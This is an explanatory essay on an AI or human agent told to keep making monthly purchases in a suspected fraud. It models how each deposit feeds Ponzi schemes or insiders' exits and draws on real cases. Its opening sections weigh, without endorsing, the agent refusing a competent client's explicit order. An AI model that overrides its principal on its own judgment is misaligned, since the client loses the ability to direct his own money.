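# Continuing to buy into a suspected fraud: harm to others, the agent's grounds for refusing, and clawback risk

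## What is the problem when someone insists on buying into a suspected fraud?

People often have a broker, a bank or, lately, software invest for them, for example by buying the same thing every month until told to stop. Occasionally the investment turns out to be a fraud, or looks very much like one, and the client hears the evidence and says to keep buying. The money is his and the order is clear. Whoever has to place the order may still hesitate, because the money goes to someone else and may help the fraud last longer or draw in more people. The question is whether that is a reason to refuse, and how it differs from wanting to save the client from himself.

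Lawyers call the person who gives an order the principal and the one who carries it out the agent. A human broker or a bank can be an agent, and an AI system can do the same job whatever its legal status. Courts and finance writers also use "principal" for the sum an investor has put into a scheme, but calling that sum "money paid in" avoids confusion. A standing instruction is an order to repeat an action, such as a monthly purchase, until the principal says to stop.

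### A thousand dollars a month

Suppose a buyer tells an AI agent to put $1,000 into a product on the first of each month. After a year, the buyer has paid in $12,000. Then an analyst publishes a detailed case that the product is a fraud, and a financial regulator sues the people who run it. The agent explains this to the buyer and recommends stopping. The buyer understands the explanation but tells the agent to carry on.

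To keep the answer from being obvious, we assume that the buyer is a competent adult spending his own money, that no court has frozen the product or forbidden anyone to buy it, and that he has just told the agent what he wants. A standing instruction is awkward because the agent has to decide again before each monthly purchase, and by then more may have come out about the product.

Retail brokers made this a practical case in 2026. On 27 May the American broker Robinhood (2026) let customers connect their own AI agents to a separate account, where the agents can place share orders "without your direct input on each transaction". On 1 June Interactive Brokers (2026) let Anthropic's model Claude draft trades, but still required the client to approve every one. In late September, according to *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions* (Roberts, 2026), Robinhood began offering agents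 inside its own app to roughly 29 million customers. These agents need approval for each trade by default, but the customer can switch that requirement off. Robinhood (2026) also announced a feature called Loops, which turns a strategy into a "standing, ongoing instruction". With approval on, the agent only prepares the thirteenth purchase and the buyer confirms it himself, but with approval off, the agent can place the order without anyone confirming it.

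### Two kinds of fraud

A Ponzi scheme is a fraud that pays supposed returns to earlier investors out of later investors' money. It is named after Charles Ponzi, who in the 1920s promised investors 50 per cent within a few months on what he described as a trade in international mail coupons. The scheme earns little or nothing, so it needs a constant flow of new money, and it tends to collapse when recruits run short or when many investors cash out at once. Until then, it can look healthy to its investors. If the buyer's product is a Ponzi scheme, he has no market price to watch, his statement shows a balance that climbs every month, and if he asks to withdraw some of it, he may well get the money.

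In a pump-and-dump, holders of an asset that trades in a real market raise its price by deceptive promotion or trading, then sell to the buyers they have attracted. FINRA's *Avoiding Pump-and-Dump Scams*, a guide from the self-regulatory body for American brokers, describes the usual sequence: fraudsters quietly buy up much of the stock that ordinary investors can trade, promote it on social media or in encrypted group chats, and sell as the price climbs. They traditionally targeted very small companies whose shares trade away from the main exchanges. In recent years FINRA has increasingly seen them target low-priced stocks on national exchanges, which an AI agent with an ordinary brokerage account could buy.

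With crypto tokens, the insiders (those who run the scheme or knowingly profit from it) may not need to buy anything first. *From Hype to Collapse* (2026), a study of frauds on the Solana blockchain, describes operators who allot themselves a large share of a new token, wait for the price to rise, and then quickly sell it all. The study treats this as one of three ways such frauds end.

Traders call the buyers on the other side of those sales "exit liquidity" because their money lets insiders or earlier holders turn a doomed asset into cash. The crypto vendor Spark explains in its glossary that the term is neutral in ordinary finance, since every seller needs a buyer. Among crypto traders, it is a warning that you are buying from somebody who knows more than you do. DePaul University's *Pulling Back the Curtain on Rug Pulls* uses it for retail investors whom insiders attract by trading among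 wallets they control, so that the token seems to be in demand.

### Three reasons to stop

An agent could want to stop for any of three reasons, and it is easy to run them together.

One problem is the buyer's own loss. He has $12,000 in the product, and if the evidence is right, he will probably lose most of it, along with every further $1,000 he puts in. If the agent refuses to buy more for this reason, against the buyer's stated wishes, that is paternalism, which means overriding a person's choice for their own good.

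Another problem is loss to people other than the buyer and the agent. The next $1,000 might go to the insiders. It might pay an earlier investor's "returns", making the scheme look sound to the next recruit, or it might help hold up a price at which a stranger then buys. How much a single monthly purchase contributes to any of this is partly a question of fact and partly one of ethics, and the answer is not obvious for so small a sum.

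The buyer also faces legal risk. After a scheme fails, a trustee or receiver may sue investors to recover what the scheme paid them (a clawback), and an investor who had notice of the fraud is in a weaker position than one who took the money innocently. The agent's warning can therefore change the buyer's legal position, whatever he then decides. Like the loss of his stake, a clawback harms the buyer himself, but it can reach money he has already taken out and thinks is safe.

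The buyer's own loss, the harm to others and the risk of clawback are separate problems, and small changes to the example can remove one while leaving another. If the buyer is a millionaire who would never miss $1,000 a month, his own loss hardly matters, but the harm to other investors is the same. If he sells a pumped-up token at a profit, he loses nothing, though the person who bought it from him probably does. A buyer who has never withdrawn money from a Ponzi scheme has received nothing for a trustee to demand back, but he may soon lose everything he put in.

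### Who says "carry on"?

Most people paying into a fraud have not been told it is one, so they are not insisting on buying in despite a warning. Americans reported losing more than $8.6 billion to investment scams in 2025, according to FBI figures cited by ASIS International, an association of security professionals. Since early 2024, the FBI's Operation Level Up has looked for and contacted people in the middle of a cryptocurrency investment fraud. It notified 3,780 victims in 2025, and 78 per cent of them had no idea it was a scam, according to KTVU's *Crypto fraud tops FBI's annual crime report*. The other 830 or so had some idea, but the figures do not include how many of them were still sending money.

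A warning is often enough. Texas Border Business describes a man who was about to invest another $1 million and a woman who planned to sell her home and put in $500,000; neither invested any more after the FBI called. These are presumably successes that the FBI was glad to share. But some victims keep dealing with the scammers even after they have reported the scam, according to FOX 26's *Operation Level Up*. Many of these frauds are long confidence tricks in which the victim comes to trust one person, so this evidence is only a rough guide to how people react when a fund or token comes under suspicion.

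The buyer in the example is one of those who go on, and he could have quite different things in mind.

The buyer may not believe the evidence. He may think that the analyst has a grudge or has bet against the product, and that regulators dislike anything new. To him, this is a sound investment that has had some bad press, and if the price has dropped, he may be pleased to get it cheaper. He has accepted the risk of an ordinary investment, but not the risk of fraud that the agent warned him about.

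The buyer may instead believe the warnings and expect to sell in time, but that is harder than it sounds. FINRA warns that the price in a pump-and-dump can crash within seconds, after which other shareholders struggle to sell without heavy losses. Some token creators on Solana also keep the power to freeze other people's holdings while remaining free to sell their own, a scheme that *From Hype to Collapse* lists separately from the pump-and-dump. If the buyer does sell at a good price, someone else has bought at that price. Likewise, if he withdraws from a Ponzi scheme before it collapses, other investors' money covers the withdrawal.

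The last possibility is that he already holds the asset and buys more to prop it up, hoping that the price will hold or the scheme will keep paying until he can get out. With $12,000 at stake he has some motive for this, although $1,000 a month would do very little for a large Ponzi scheme. It might do more for a thinly traded token. He buys in order to support the asset, whereas a buyer who disbelieves the evidence or plans to sell early need not care whether his purchases have that effect.

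Buyers with different reasons send the agent the same message. The agent can ask a buyer for his reason, but he might not answer truthfully, and his reason may change. Someone who dismisses the evidence in month thirteen may accept it by month sixteen and keep buying because he cannot face watching the price fall.

### How good is the evidence?

"Suspected fraud" covers a good deal of ground, from a nasty comment on a message board to a conviction. A rough scale has four steps:

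1. Rumour: anonymous posts, or a general feeling that the returns are too good. Anyone can start one, and there is usually nothing to check.
2. Documented allegation: a named person sets out figures, records or contradictions that somebody else could verify.
3. Regulator's complaint: an agency such as the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices American securities markets, investigates and files a case. It has powers that a private analyst lacks, but a complaint is still one side's account.
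4. Court judgment: a court finds that there was a fraud after both sides have had their say, or the accused pleads guilty.

The steps are not always taken in time. Harry Markopolos, an analyst at a Boston investment firm, tried and failed to reproduce the fund manager Bernard Madoff's returns from information about Madoff's trades. He told the SEC of his suspicions in 2000 and several times afterwards, and in 2005 he sent it a memorandum with 29 "red flags", as Boston College's *Googled* recounts. SEC enforcement staff in New York opened an investigation in January 2006 because of his allegations. They found that Madoff had misled the agency's examiners, but the Ponzi scheme ran until he confessed in December 2008. The agency had been receiving complaints about him since 1992, according to the Senate Banking Committee's *Oversight of the Securities and Exchange Commission’s Failure* (2010),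 a hearing record in which the committee's chairman put the theft at $50 billion. The agency's inspector general concluded in *Investigation of Failure of the SEC to Uncover Bernard Madoff's Ponzi Scheme* (2009) that proper follow-up at any point from June 1992 could have exposed the scheme well before the confession.

The SEC's failure to act for 16 years was therefore no evidence that Madoff was honest. Investors were also in a worse position than the SEC to judge, because Markopolos had sent his memorandum to the agency and not to them. ABC News' *SEC mishandled Madoff probes, agency watchdog says* mentions two articles in the financial press that had raised doubts in 2001, along with six substantive complaints and five SEC probes. Madoff was sentenced to 150 years in June 2009, after the money was gone. On the schedule in the example, someone who began buying when Markopolos first went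 to the SEC, and kept buying while waiting for certainty, would have paid in roughly $100,000 by the time Madoff confessed.

The case of DEBT Box, a small crypto firm in Utah, points the other way. In July 2023 the SEC sued it for allegedly defrauding investors of nearly $50 million. The agency persuaded a federal judge, Robert Shelby, to freeze DEBT Box's assets before the firm knew of the case, telling him that it was closing its bank accounts and preparing to leave the country. By March 2024 Shelby had found that crucial evidence for the freeze "lacked any basis" and that the agency's lawyers had known it. Schwartz (2024) reports in *Judge slams SEC for 'gross abuse of power' in crypto case* that Shelby sanctioned the SEC for bad faith, and the law firm Ballard Spahr (2024) puts the agency's bill at more than $1 million.

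Shelby's ruling dealt with how the SEC had obtained the freeze. It did not clear DEBT Box of the underlying charge, so the case doesn't prove that the complaint was false. It does show that a complaint can contain serious misstatements. It also shows that an emergency order from a judge who has heard only one side is closer to a complaint than to a judgment as evidence of fraud, however official it looks. Two famous cases cannot show how often regulators miss a fraud or accuse the wrong firm.

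The product in the example has reached the third step. It faces an analyst's documented allegation and a regulator's complaint, but there has been no judgment. At that point, most informed observers may well call it a fraud, but a buyer who disbelieves them can still correctly say that no court has found it to be one.

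## Where does money paid into a Ponzi scheme go, and does it prolong the scheme?

Suppose the product in the example is a Ponzi scheme, and the agent sends the thirteenth $1,000. The money arrives in a bank account or crypto wallet that holds all the investors' deposits. The operators add $1,000 to the balance on the buyer's statement and invest none of it. Over the next few days, other investors ask for some of their money, and the operators pay them from the same account. They also use the account to pay themselves, their sales staff and the rent.

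The buyer's $1,000 goes into a pool of cash which, unless somebody stops the scheme first, will go to earlier investors or to the people running it. Nobody can tell which investor received his particular dollars, and for most purposes it doesn't matter.

*In re Fairfield Sentry Ltd* (2025), a decision of the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit, quotes the case record on what Madoff did with money from one group of investment funds. He used it to pay other clients or misappropriated it, and he bought none of the securities shown on the funds' statements. When the funds withdrew money, they received the deposits of more recent investors.

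A Ponzi scheme has two balances: the total on investors' statements, which grows at whatever rate the operators have promised, and the cash in the account. The scheme fails when the cash runs out, but investors see only the total on their statements.

### How much time does $1,000 buy?

Let *i* be the amount that other people deposit each day, *p* the amount that the operators pay out to earlier investors, and *s* the amount that insiders take, including commissions and running costs. Then

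daily change in cash = *i* − *p* − *s*.

If deposits are smaller than payouts and takings together, the cash shrinks by *p* + *s* − *i* every day. A scheme with *B* dollars left will last *B*/(*p* + *s* − *i*) days. With an extra deposit of *D* dollars, it lasts (*B* + *D*)/(*p* + *s* − *i*) days, so the deposit has bought

*D*/(*p* + *s* − *i*) days.

The cash already in the account drops out of the answer. Only the size of the deposit and the daily shortfall matter.

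Suppose, using invented figures, that others deposit $900,000 a day, earlier investors draw $800,000 and insiders take $200,000. The scheme loses $100,000 a day, so the buyer's $1,000 keeps it going for a hundredth of a day, or about 14 minutes. In that time, other people pay in $9,000, earlier investors draw $8,000 and insiders take $2,000.

So $1,000 from the buyer lets the scheme collect $9,000 from other people, which is dreadful for them. Of the $10,000 total, $8,000 goes to other investors, who would have got nothing if the scheme had failed 14 minutes sooner, and insiders take $2,000. The buyer loses $1,000, and other investors as a group lose another $1,000. With no real investment returns, investors taken together always lose exactly what the insiders take, and the rest of the money moves from one investor to another.

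How the loss divides between the buyer and everyone else depends heavily on how close the scheme is to breaking even. In the table below, payouts stay at $800,000 a day and insiders' takings at $200,000, while other people's deposits vary.

| Others' deposits per day | Time bought by $1,000 | Others pay in | Earlier investors draw | Insiders take | Net result for other investors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
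| $990,000 | 2.4 hours | $99,000 | $80,000 | $20,000 | −$19,000 |
| $900,000 | 14 minutes | $9,000 | $8,000 | $2,000 | −$1,000 |
| $800,000 | 7 minutes | $4,000 | $4,000 | $1,000 | $0 |
| $500,000 | 3 minutes | $1,000 | $1,600 | $400 | +$600 |

If a scheme takes in almost as much as it pays out, a small deposit keeps it running for a long time, and other investors lose many times what the buyer paid. If the scheme is already failing fast, the same deposit prolongs it very little, and other investors as a group may even gain at the buyer's expense. But the investors who gain and those who lose are different people, and whether a payment to one victim can make up for a loss to another is a moral question.

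### When the calculation fails

The formula assumes that the scheme ends when it runs out of cash, which isn't always true. If the police are going to arrest the operators on 1 March whatever happens, the buyer's $1,000 does not prolong the scheme. Some or all of it may still be in the account when they are arrested, in which case a receiver (someone a court appoints to gather what is left) can share it among the victims. The operators may also have taken more for themselves because more was available.

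If the operators plan to disappear with the cash on a day of their choosing, a new deposit doesn't prolong the scheme but does increase the amount they take.

The formula also assumes steady deposits and withdrawals, but both change in response to news. After a regulator's complaint, new deposits might fall to $200,000 a day and withdrawal requests jump to $5 million. If the operators tried to meet them all, $1,000 would last about 17 seconds. The formula also leaves out recruitment. Investors recommend a scheme that pays promptly, so a deposit that helps to cover this week's withdrawals could bring in next week's recruits. A $1,000 deposit would most likely have no effect on other people's confidence, but there is a small chance that it would cover the one payment whose failure would have started a panic.

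Finally, the scheme may still be growing. If others deposit $1.2 million a day while payouts and takings still total $1 million, the cash rises by $200,000 a day. The formula then gives a negative number of days, which is meaningless because no collapse is approaching. The buyer's $1,000 joins a reserve and may postpone the collapse once growth has stopped, provided that the insiders haven't spent it and the buyer hasn't taken it back.

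### Deposits that come back out

Most people who put money into a Ponzi scheme hope to take out more, so a deposit today also creates a withdrawal later. Artzrouni (2009), in *The mathematics of Ponzi schemes*, built a model around this. Cash in the fund rises with new deposits and any interest that the fund really earns, and falls with withdrawals. Investors withdraw a constant share of their promised balances, including the fictitious returns. If *r* is the promised annual rate and *w* the annual rate of withdrawal, someone who deposited *D* dollars *t* years ago is now withdrawing at a yearly rate of

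*w* × *D* × e^((*r* − *w*)*t*).

When the promised rate is higher than the withdrawal rate, that amount grows forever. Low withdrawals therefore help the operators keep cash in the account now, but leave a larger fictitious balance for investors to draw on later.

Artzrouni fitted the model to Charles Ponzi's own scheme, which offered to double investors' money in 90 days. It took in about $10 million between 26 December 1919 and 26 July 1920, including $200,000 on the last day. The fit is crude, as Artzrouni acknowledges, and the withdrawal rate is its least reliable part. In the fitted model, Ponzi owed his investors $12 million by the end and had about $7.8 million in cash.

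If Ponzi had stayed in business and deposits had held steady at $200,000 a day, their highest level, the fund would have run out of money about nine months later. Its cash would have kept rising for roughly the first four months. But with the fitted rates, the formula gives withdrawals that grow from roughly $48,000 a day at the start to more than $470,000 by the end. A Ponzi scheme can therefore fail even if recruitment never slows, because steady deposits cannot keep up with promised returns that compound.

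At the same rates, the fund is losing about $274,000 a day by the end of those nine months, so a $1,000 deposit made on 26 July 1920 and never withdrawn would have kept it going for an extra five minutes. But an investor who withdrew at the average rate would have taken out about $1,750 by then, so their deposit would have brought the collapse forward by about four minutes. On these figures, an average deposit supports the fund for about six months and drains it after that.

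These minutes are only as accurate as the fit, but the reversal happens in any scheme that lasts long enough to pay people more than they put in. The buyer in the example therefore affects how long the scheme lasts through his withdrawals as well as his purchases. If he keeps buying and takes nothing out, all $13,000 has helped keep the scheme running. If he starts cashing in his supposed gains, he may shorten its life, but he does so by taking other investors' money.

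Artzrouni also asked how a fund that promises more than it earns could stay solvent indefinitely. In his example, investors contribute $1 million a year and withdraw 12 per cent of their balances each year, while the fund promises 15 per cent and earns 4 per cent. The manager would have to put in at least $275 million of his own at the start. Artzrouni calls this a "philanthropic Ponzi scheme", since the manager would do better to invest that sum and keep the proceeds.

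### Growth and lock-up periods

Parodi (2026), in *From Ponzi Schemes to Benign Investment Dynamics*, calculates how fast deposits must grow to sustain a scheme that pays every investor a fixed return each period and repays the original deposit at the end. In the simplest case, nobody leaves, the fund earns nothing and the operators take nothing. New deposits then cover the payments as long as the number of investors grows each period by at least the promised rate of return. At 10 per cent a month, the scheme needs 10 per cent more investors every month, or about 31 times as many after three years.

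Under the cash equation, a scheme with no growth, no new deposits and no insiders' takings lasts for as many periods as its cash will cover at the current rate of payouts.

Perepelitsa (2021), in *Investing in crypto*, finds the same threshold in a version of Artzrouni's model where investors must wait before withdrawing. If deposits grow faster than the promised rate, the scheme stays solvent indefinitely. No scheme has the unlimited supply of investors this would require, but one that is still small compared with its pool of recruits can behave for years as if it did.

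Parodi gives an example of how misleading those years can be. Growth is 9.95 per cent per period and the promised return is 10 per cent, so the scheme is failing by a twentieth of a percentage point, though it also earns 2 per cent on its cash. The cash rises for about 67 periods and runs out roughly 20 periods later. Even somebody with access to the bank account would have seen the balance rise for more than three-quarters of the scheme's life.

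In more realistic versions, the pool of investors is limited, so growth slows as the pool empties. Growth can start well above the promised return and later fall below it. A deposit made in the early phase adds to a surplus. Once growth falls below the promised return, the scheme draws down that surplus, and an extra deposit has the effect that the cash equation describes.

Many Ponzi schemes also lock investors in for a while, as honest hedge funds do. A lock-up period helps a young scheme because nobody can withdraw during its first months, but one set of Parodi's runs shows that a longer lock-up can also make a scheme collapse. In these runs, the operators put in some of their own money at the start, and the fund earns 3 per cent per period but promises 5.2 per cent. With a lock-up of seven periods, the fund collapses in period 81. With six, it pays everyone in full but the operators lose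 some of their stake. With five, it pays everyone in full and the operators make a profit. The longer lock-up does more harm because more investors are in the fund at once, all collecting a higher return than the fund earns.

The shorter lock-ups work only because the fund has real earnings to draw on as its investors leave. Parodi finds that a fund with no market income goes bankrupt however long the lock-up. An outright fraud that invests nothing has no such income, so a lock-up can change when it collapses but can't prevent it. The lock-up does affect the buyer's part in the fraud. If the agent buys a product with a six-month lock-up, the buyer can't withdraw the money for six months, even if he changes his mind the next day, and the operators can use it throughout.

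### Madoff: new money and a run

Madoff's scheme ended much as the cash equation would suggest. During the 2008 financial crisis, clients who needed cash or were frightened asked to withdraw more than the new money coming in could cover.

Madoff's scheme lasted so long partly because of feeder funds, which collected money from their own clients and passed it on to him. Fairfield Sentry was the largest. At the end of October 2008, its statements showed more than $6 billion invested with Madoff, but those investments did not exist. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit quoted a description from the record of the Fairfield funds as having "unknowingly supported" the fraud. They attracted new investors, whose money let Madoff pay earlier clients who wanted to leave, and those payments kept his strategy looking successful.

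This is good evidence that deposits can prolong a Ponzi scheme, partly by protecting its reputation. But it concerns billions of dollars arriving over many years, so it doesn't show that each client's contribution made a noticeable difference. The funds also took money out, and their liquidators later sued to recover more than $6 billion that the funds had paid to departing investors shortly before the collapse. Fairfield therefore both supplied and withdrew large sums, and its effect on the date of the collapse depends on the difference, which the court did not need to calculate.

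A small deposit also does little to prolong a scheme during a run. If withdrawal requests exceed new money by $1 billion a month, $1,000 covers the shortfall for less than three seconds. Someone who keeps making monthly payments at that stage is mostly giving money to whoever is ahead of him in the withdrawal queue.

### Stanford: eleven years of growth

Robert Allen Stanford sold certificates of deposit from his bank in Antigua, promising high and supposedly safe returns. The SEC Office of Inspector General's *Investigation of the SEC's Response to Concerns Regarding Robert Allen Stanford's Alleged Ponzi Scheme* (2010) found that the agency's Fort Worth examiners had suspected him since 1997. They examined his American business in 1997, 1998, 2002 and 2004, and each time concluded that the certificates were probably a Ponzi scheme or something similar. Over those years the suspected fraud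 grew from $250 million to $1.5 billion. The enforcement staff made no serious effort to investigate until late 2005, and the SEC did not sue until February 2009, when it alleged that the bank had sold about $8 billion of certificates. A court later sentenced Stanford to 110 years in prison.

Growth from $250 million to $1.5 billion in seven years is about 29 per cent a year, which could cover a lot of promised interest. If the scheme was not facing a shortage of cash during that time, a client's deposit can't have saved it from one. A lawsuit finally stopped Stanford, and its timing owed a good deal to Madoff's exposure, which made the Stanford investigation more urgent. At first, this looks like the case of the arrest on a fixed date, in which an extra deposit does not prolong the scheme.

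However, the regulators' timing did depend partly on whether investors were getting paid. In June 2003 Hugh Wright, of the Fort Worth examination staff, explained in an email why it would be very difficult to prove that Stanford was running a Ponzi scheme. His reasons included that the records were in Antigua and that, as far as he knew, no investor had ever complained. (An elderly investor's daughter had written to the office the year before.) People who get their interest on time seldom complain, so the new money that paid it may also have helped delay the lawsuit, although nobody could say by how many days.

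If the $1.5 billion and $8 billion figures measure the same thing, which is uncertain, Stanford's bank took in about $4 million a day between the end of 2004 and the lawsuit. Some of that may have been existing clients renewing their certificates. Even so, prolonging a scheme of that size by a few weeks could cost investors far more than any ordinary client put in.

Some of the people selling the certificates saw the warning signs. In 2003 an anonymous insider wrote to regulators that Stanford seemed to be paying returns and expenses out of clients' money. The SEC Office of Inspector General identifies the writer as Leyla Basagoitia, a financial adviser who said the firm had fired her in November 2002 for refusing to sell the certificates to her clients. Her refusal kept her own clients' money out of the bank, at least while she was advising them, but it did not visibly slow the bank's growth.

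### Goliath Ventures: dividing up the dollars

A 2026 case roughly shows how the money divides between investors and insiders. On 11 August the SEC sued Goliath Ventures, a crypto firm, and its founder Christopher Delgado, alleging that they raised at least $425 million from more than 1,300 investors in a Ponzi scheme (*Goliath Ventures, Inc.; Christopher A. Delgado*, 2026). The alleged fraud ran from January 2023 to January 2026, according to the agency's *Complaint for Injunctive and Other Relief* (2026). The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates American derivatives markets, sued the same day, alleging a total of at least $397 million from roughly 1,600 customers (Chepkova, *CFTC Sues Goliath Ventures Over $397 Million Crypto Ponzi Scheme*, 2026).

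Delgado pleaded guilty to wire fraud, conspiracy and money laundering, as the U.S. Attorney's Office, Middle District of Florida, announced in *Goliath Ventures CEO Pleads Guilty to Cryptocurrency Fraud Scheme Conspiracy*, so the fraud is no longer just an allegation. The regulators' exact figures are still claims, and they differ slightly.

Goliath said it would put investors' money in crypto liquidity pools, which are shared stocks of tokens that earn fees when other people trade against them. It guaranteed that investors would get their money back and promised 10 per cent a month, according to InvestmentNews' *SEC accuses crypto firm founder of running $425 million Ponzi scheme* (2026). The SEC alleges that none of the money went into the pools. If so, Goliath earned nothing from them and was in the position Parodi describes, where the number of investors has to grow by 10 per cent every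 month just to keep up the payments.

The SEC alleges that Delgado diverted at least $51 million, according to Cointelegraph's *SEC, CFTC sue Goliath Ventures over $400M crypto Ponzi scheme* (2026). Investors lost at least $250 million, according to Investment Executive's *SEC, CFTC charge crypto Ponzi schemer*. Given the SEC's total of $425 million, this suggests that about $175 million went back to investors. On these figures, roughly $410 of an average $1,000 deposit went to other investors and at least $120 to Delgado. The remaining $470 or so may have been spent on commissions and running costs, or may still be held somewhere a receiver could find it.

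These shares are approximate because the loss figure and the total come from different proceedings, and the $250 million may count only net losers (investors who took out less than they paid in). If so, some of their losses went to net winners, who took out more than they paid in, and investors got back more than $175 million in total. Either way, a large part of the money did not go back to any investor.

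Goliath took in an average of about $390,000 a day over the three years, based on the SEC's total. That gives some idea of what an extra day of the fraud could cost, but not of how much longer a given deposit kept the scheme running. Estimating that would require the daily shortfall in the last weeks, when deposits, payouts and the founder's takings were all probably changing fast. An agent deciding whether to make the thirteenth purchase has even less information, because the operators of a live scheme will not show it the account.

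## How does buying a pumped-up asset let insiders cash out?

If the product in the example is a share or token with a pumped-up price, the thirteenth $1,000 goes to whoever sells to the agent, not into an account that the operators control. The seller could be an insider, or an ordinary investor who bought last week and has become nervous. The agent usually cannot find out which.

This makes a market purchase different from a Ponzi deposit. A deposit gives the operators cash to pay other investors, and leaves the depositor with a balance that they owe him and probably won't pay. A purchase pays one seller once, and afterwards nobody owes the buyer anything, so he can get his money back only by selling to somebody else. The purchase also raises the price slightly, which affects people who had no part in the trade.

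### A pump-and-dump from start to finish

The U.S. Department of Justice's *United States of America v. Lim Xiang Jie Cedric* (2025) is an indictment of seven people from Malaysia and Taiwan over an alleged pump-and-dump of shares in China Liberal Education, a small company on the Nasdaq exchange. It gives dates and amounts for each stage of the alleged scheme, from the build-up of shares to the collapse in price. The charges are still allegations, and in February 2026 the department said that the defendants were not in custody.

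The company had told the public it had about 29 million shares. At the end of December 2024, it issued about 240 million more without announcing it. In January, the seven defendants received shares directly from the company and put about 55 million of them into American brokerage accounts. Meanwhile, people in China posing as American investment advisers were messaging investors to urge them to buy.

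Six of the seven sold most or all of their shares on 22 and 23 January. One broker then barred four of them from selling any more. Over the next few days, those four allegedly placed more than 2,500 orders to buy a total of 56 million shares and immediately cancelled them, to make demand look strong.

The company disclosed the extra shares on 27 January, when the price was about $7.30. The seventh defendant still sold 7.3 million shares on 29 January for about $56 million, or nearly $7.70 each. The next day the price closed at about $0.14, which left someone who had bought $1,000 of shares at $7.30 with about $19. Altogether the seven defendants had sold about 53 million shares for roughly $300 million, and more than 600 American investors lost almost all of their investment.

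The people who bought on 29 January were in a similar position to the buyer in the example because the damaging information was already public, although many of them had probably not seen it. The last defendant could not have sold that day without buyers. The government has recovered some of the money through forfeiture, and more than $200 million is now available to compensate victims.

According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Co-CEO of Chinese Publicly Traded Technology Company and Financial Advisor Indicted*, a group of insiders paid nothing for more than 70 million shares of Ostin Technology, another small Nasdaq company. Sales during the promotion brought in more than $110 million, and the shares lost over 94 per cent of their value in one day in June 2025.

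The U.S. Department of Justice's *Hong Kong Businessman Indicted for Role in Filing False SEC Investment Adviser* describes a scheme in which promoters allegedly used WhatsApp chats to promise investors returns of 300 to 500 per cent and full compensation for any losses. While investors were following the promoters' advice to buy the stock, as much as $211 million of it was sold through foreign brokerage accounts.

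### Who receives the money?

Even at the height of a pump, most sellers may be outsiders. In early June 2025, hundreds of identical social media posts promoted CTRL Group, a small Hong Kong marketing company, and linked to a Discord group chat. On 3 June the stock opened at $7.12 and closed at $32.90, and about 44 million shares were traded. *U.S. Attorney Announces Recovery Of $19.5 Million* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, 2026) alleges that ten accounts, most of them connected by shared internet or device addresses, sold about 1.07 million shares for about $12 million, mostly during the promotion.

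Even if those accounts had sold all their shares on 3 June, they would have supplied only about one in forty of the shares bought that day. Unless the scheme had many members prosecutors have not found, a typical buyer's money went to someone outside it, perhaps a day trader who had bought an hour earlier.

Even buying from an outsider helps the insiders. It leaves fewer shares for sale alongside theirs, so they can sell at a slightly better price.

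### What $1,000 does to a small market

Many crypto tokens trade through an automated pool, where the effect on the price is easy to calculate. The pool holds tokens and cash (in practice, the cash is usually another cryptocurrency). A buyer puts in cash and takes out tokens, and a seller does the reverse. If *N* is the number of tokens in the pool and *C* the amount of cash, a program sets the terms of each trade so that

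*N* × *C* = constant.

The price of a token at any moment is *C*/*N*.

Suppose the pool charges no fees and holds 1,000,000 tokens and $100,000, so a token costs $0.10. The agent puts in $1,000. With $101,000 in the pool, the formula leaves 990,099 tokens there, so the agent receives 9,901. The price is now about $0.102.

An insider then sells 100,000 tokens. The pool now has 1,090,099 tokens, and the formula leaves $91,735 in cash, so the insider receives $9,265. Without the buyer's $1,000 purchase, the same sale would have brought in $9,091, which is $174 less.

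The other $826 is still in the pool. If the buyer sold his tokens straight away, he would get it back and lose only the $174 that the insider gained. If others sell first, they will take some of it.

The insider's share of the $1,000 grows as he sells more.

| Tokens the insider sells | Proceeds without the purchase | Proceeds with it | Insider's gain from the $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | $990 | $1,010 | $20 |
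| 100,000 | $9,091 | $9,265 | $174 |
| 500,000 | $33,333 | $33,890 | $557 |
| 1,000,000 | $50,000 | $50,751 | $751 |
| 9,000,000 | $90,000 | $90,990 | $990 |

For a purchase that is small compared with the pool, an insider who sells *S* tokens collects a share of roughly

1 − (*N*/(*N* + *S*))².

How much the insiders collect therefore depends on how many tokens they have to sell compared with how many are in the pool. *A Midsummer Meme's Dream* (Mongardini and Mei, 2025), a study of meme coins (tokens that trade on jokes, celebrities and fashions), reports that the ten largest holders owned 78 per cent of the supply on average in 385 fast-rising tokens. Not all large holders are insiders. But if these ten were, and they sold everything into a pool that held all the remaining tokens, they would collect about 95 per cent of the buyer's $1,000.

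In a deep market, the insider gets a tiny share of the buyer's money. If the pool held 100 million tokens and $10 million, the price would still start at $0.10, but the buyer's $1,000 would add only about $2 to what an insider receives for selling 100,000 tokens.

Insiders who supplied the pool's cash and tokens may not need to sell anything. They may be able to withdraw everything in the pool, which traders call a rug pull. They would then leave with $101,000 instead of $100,000, taking the buyer's entire $1,000.

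### How the purchase harms other buyers

The next person to buy pays a higher price. In the small pool, a second $1,000 purchase gets 9,707 tokens instead of 9,901, about 2 per cent fewer. But if the token ends up worthless, a buyer who was always going to spend $1,000 loses $1,000 at either price. The higher price costs him something only if he sells while the token still has value, or if he wanted a fixed number of tokens and paid more to get them. Outsiders who already hold the token and want to sell benefit from the higher price, just as the insiders do.

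The purchase also sends a false signal. People who see the price and trading volume rising may conclude that other buyers have looked into the token and like it. They can't see that one of those buyers is an AI agent following a standing instruction after advising against it.

Manipulators create the same impression through wash trading, in which the same people buy and sell a token back and forth so that it looks popular. Mongardini and Mei found that the median total trading volume on a day with wash trading was only $830. That can be enough to matter, because some websites rank tokens by trading volume and others require a minimum volume before they list a token. For a token that small, the buyer's real $1,000 could raise its ranking as much as a day of fake trading.

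Mongardini and Mei also found 72 cases in which a few purchases caused a sharp jump in price. The median amount spent was $54, and in half of the cases the price rose by more than 500 per cent. By the pool formula, $54 can raise the price that much only if the pool holds less than about $40 in cash, so these tokens were nearly dead. But an agent that bought $1,000 of one of them would unintentionally create a huge spike on its price chart.

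For the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Bound to Fail* (2026), Democratic staff interviewed three people who had bought $TRUMP, a meme coin that Donald Trump launched three days before his second inauguration in January 2025. One belonged to an online trading group that was "looking at the volume and some of the other wallets involved" when she decided to put in over $10,000. All three felt that Trump's promotion made the coin seem legitimate, and one invested more after he posted about it again. The sample is small and was chosen by Trump's political opponents, so it doesn't show how common this is, but the accounts suggest that trading activity was only one of several things that attracted these buyers. A single $1,000 purchase would have been too small to notice in a market of that size.

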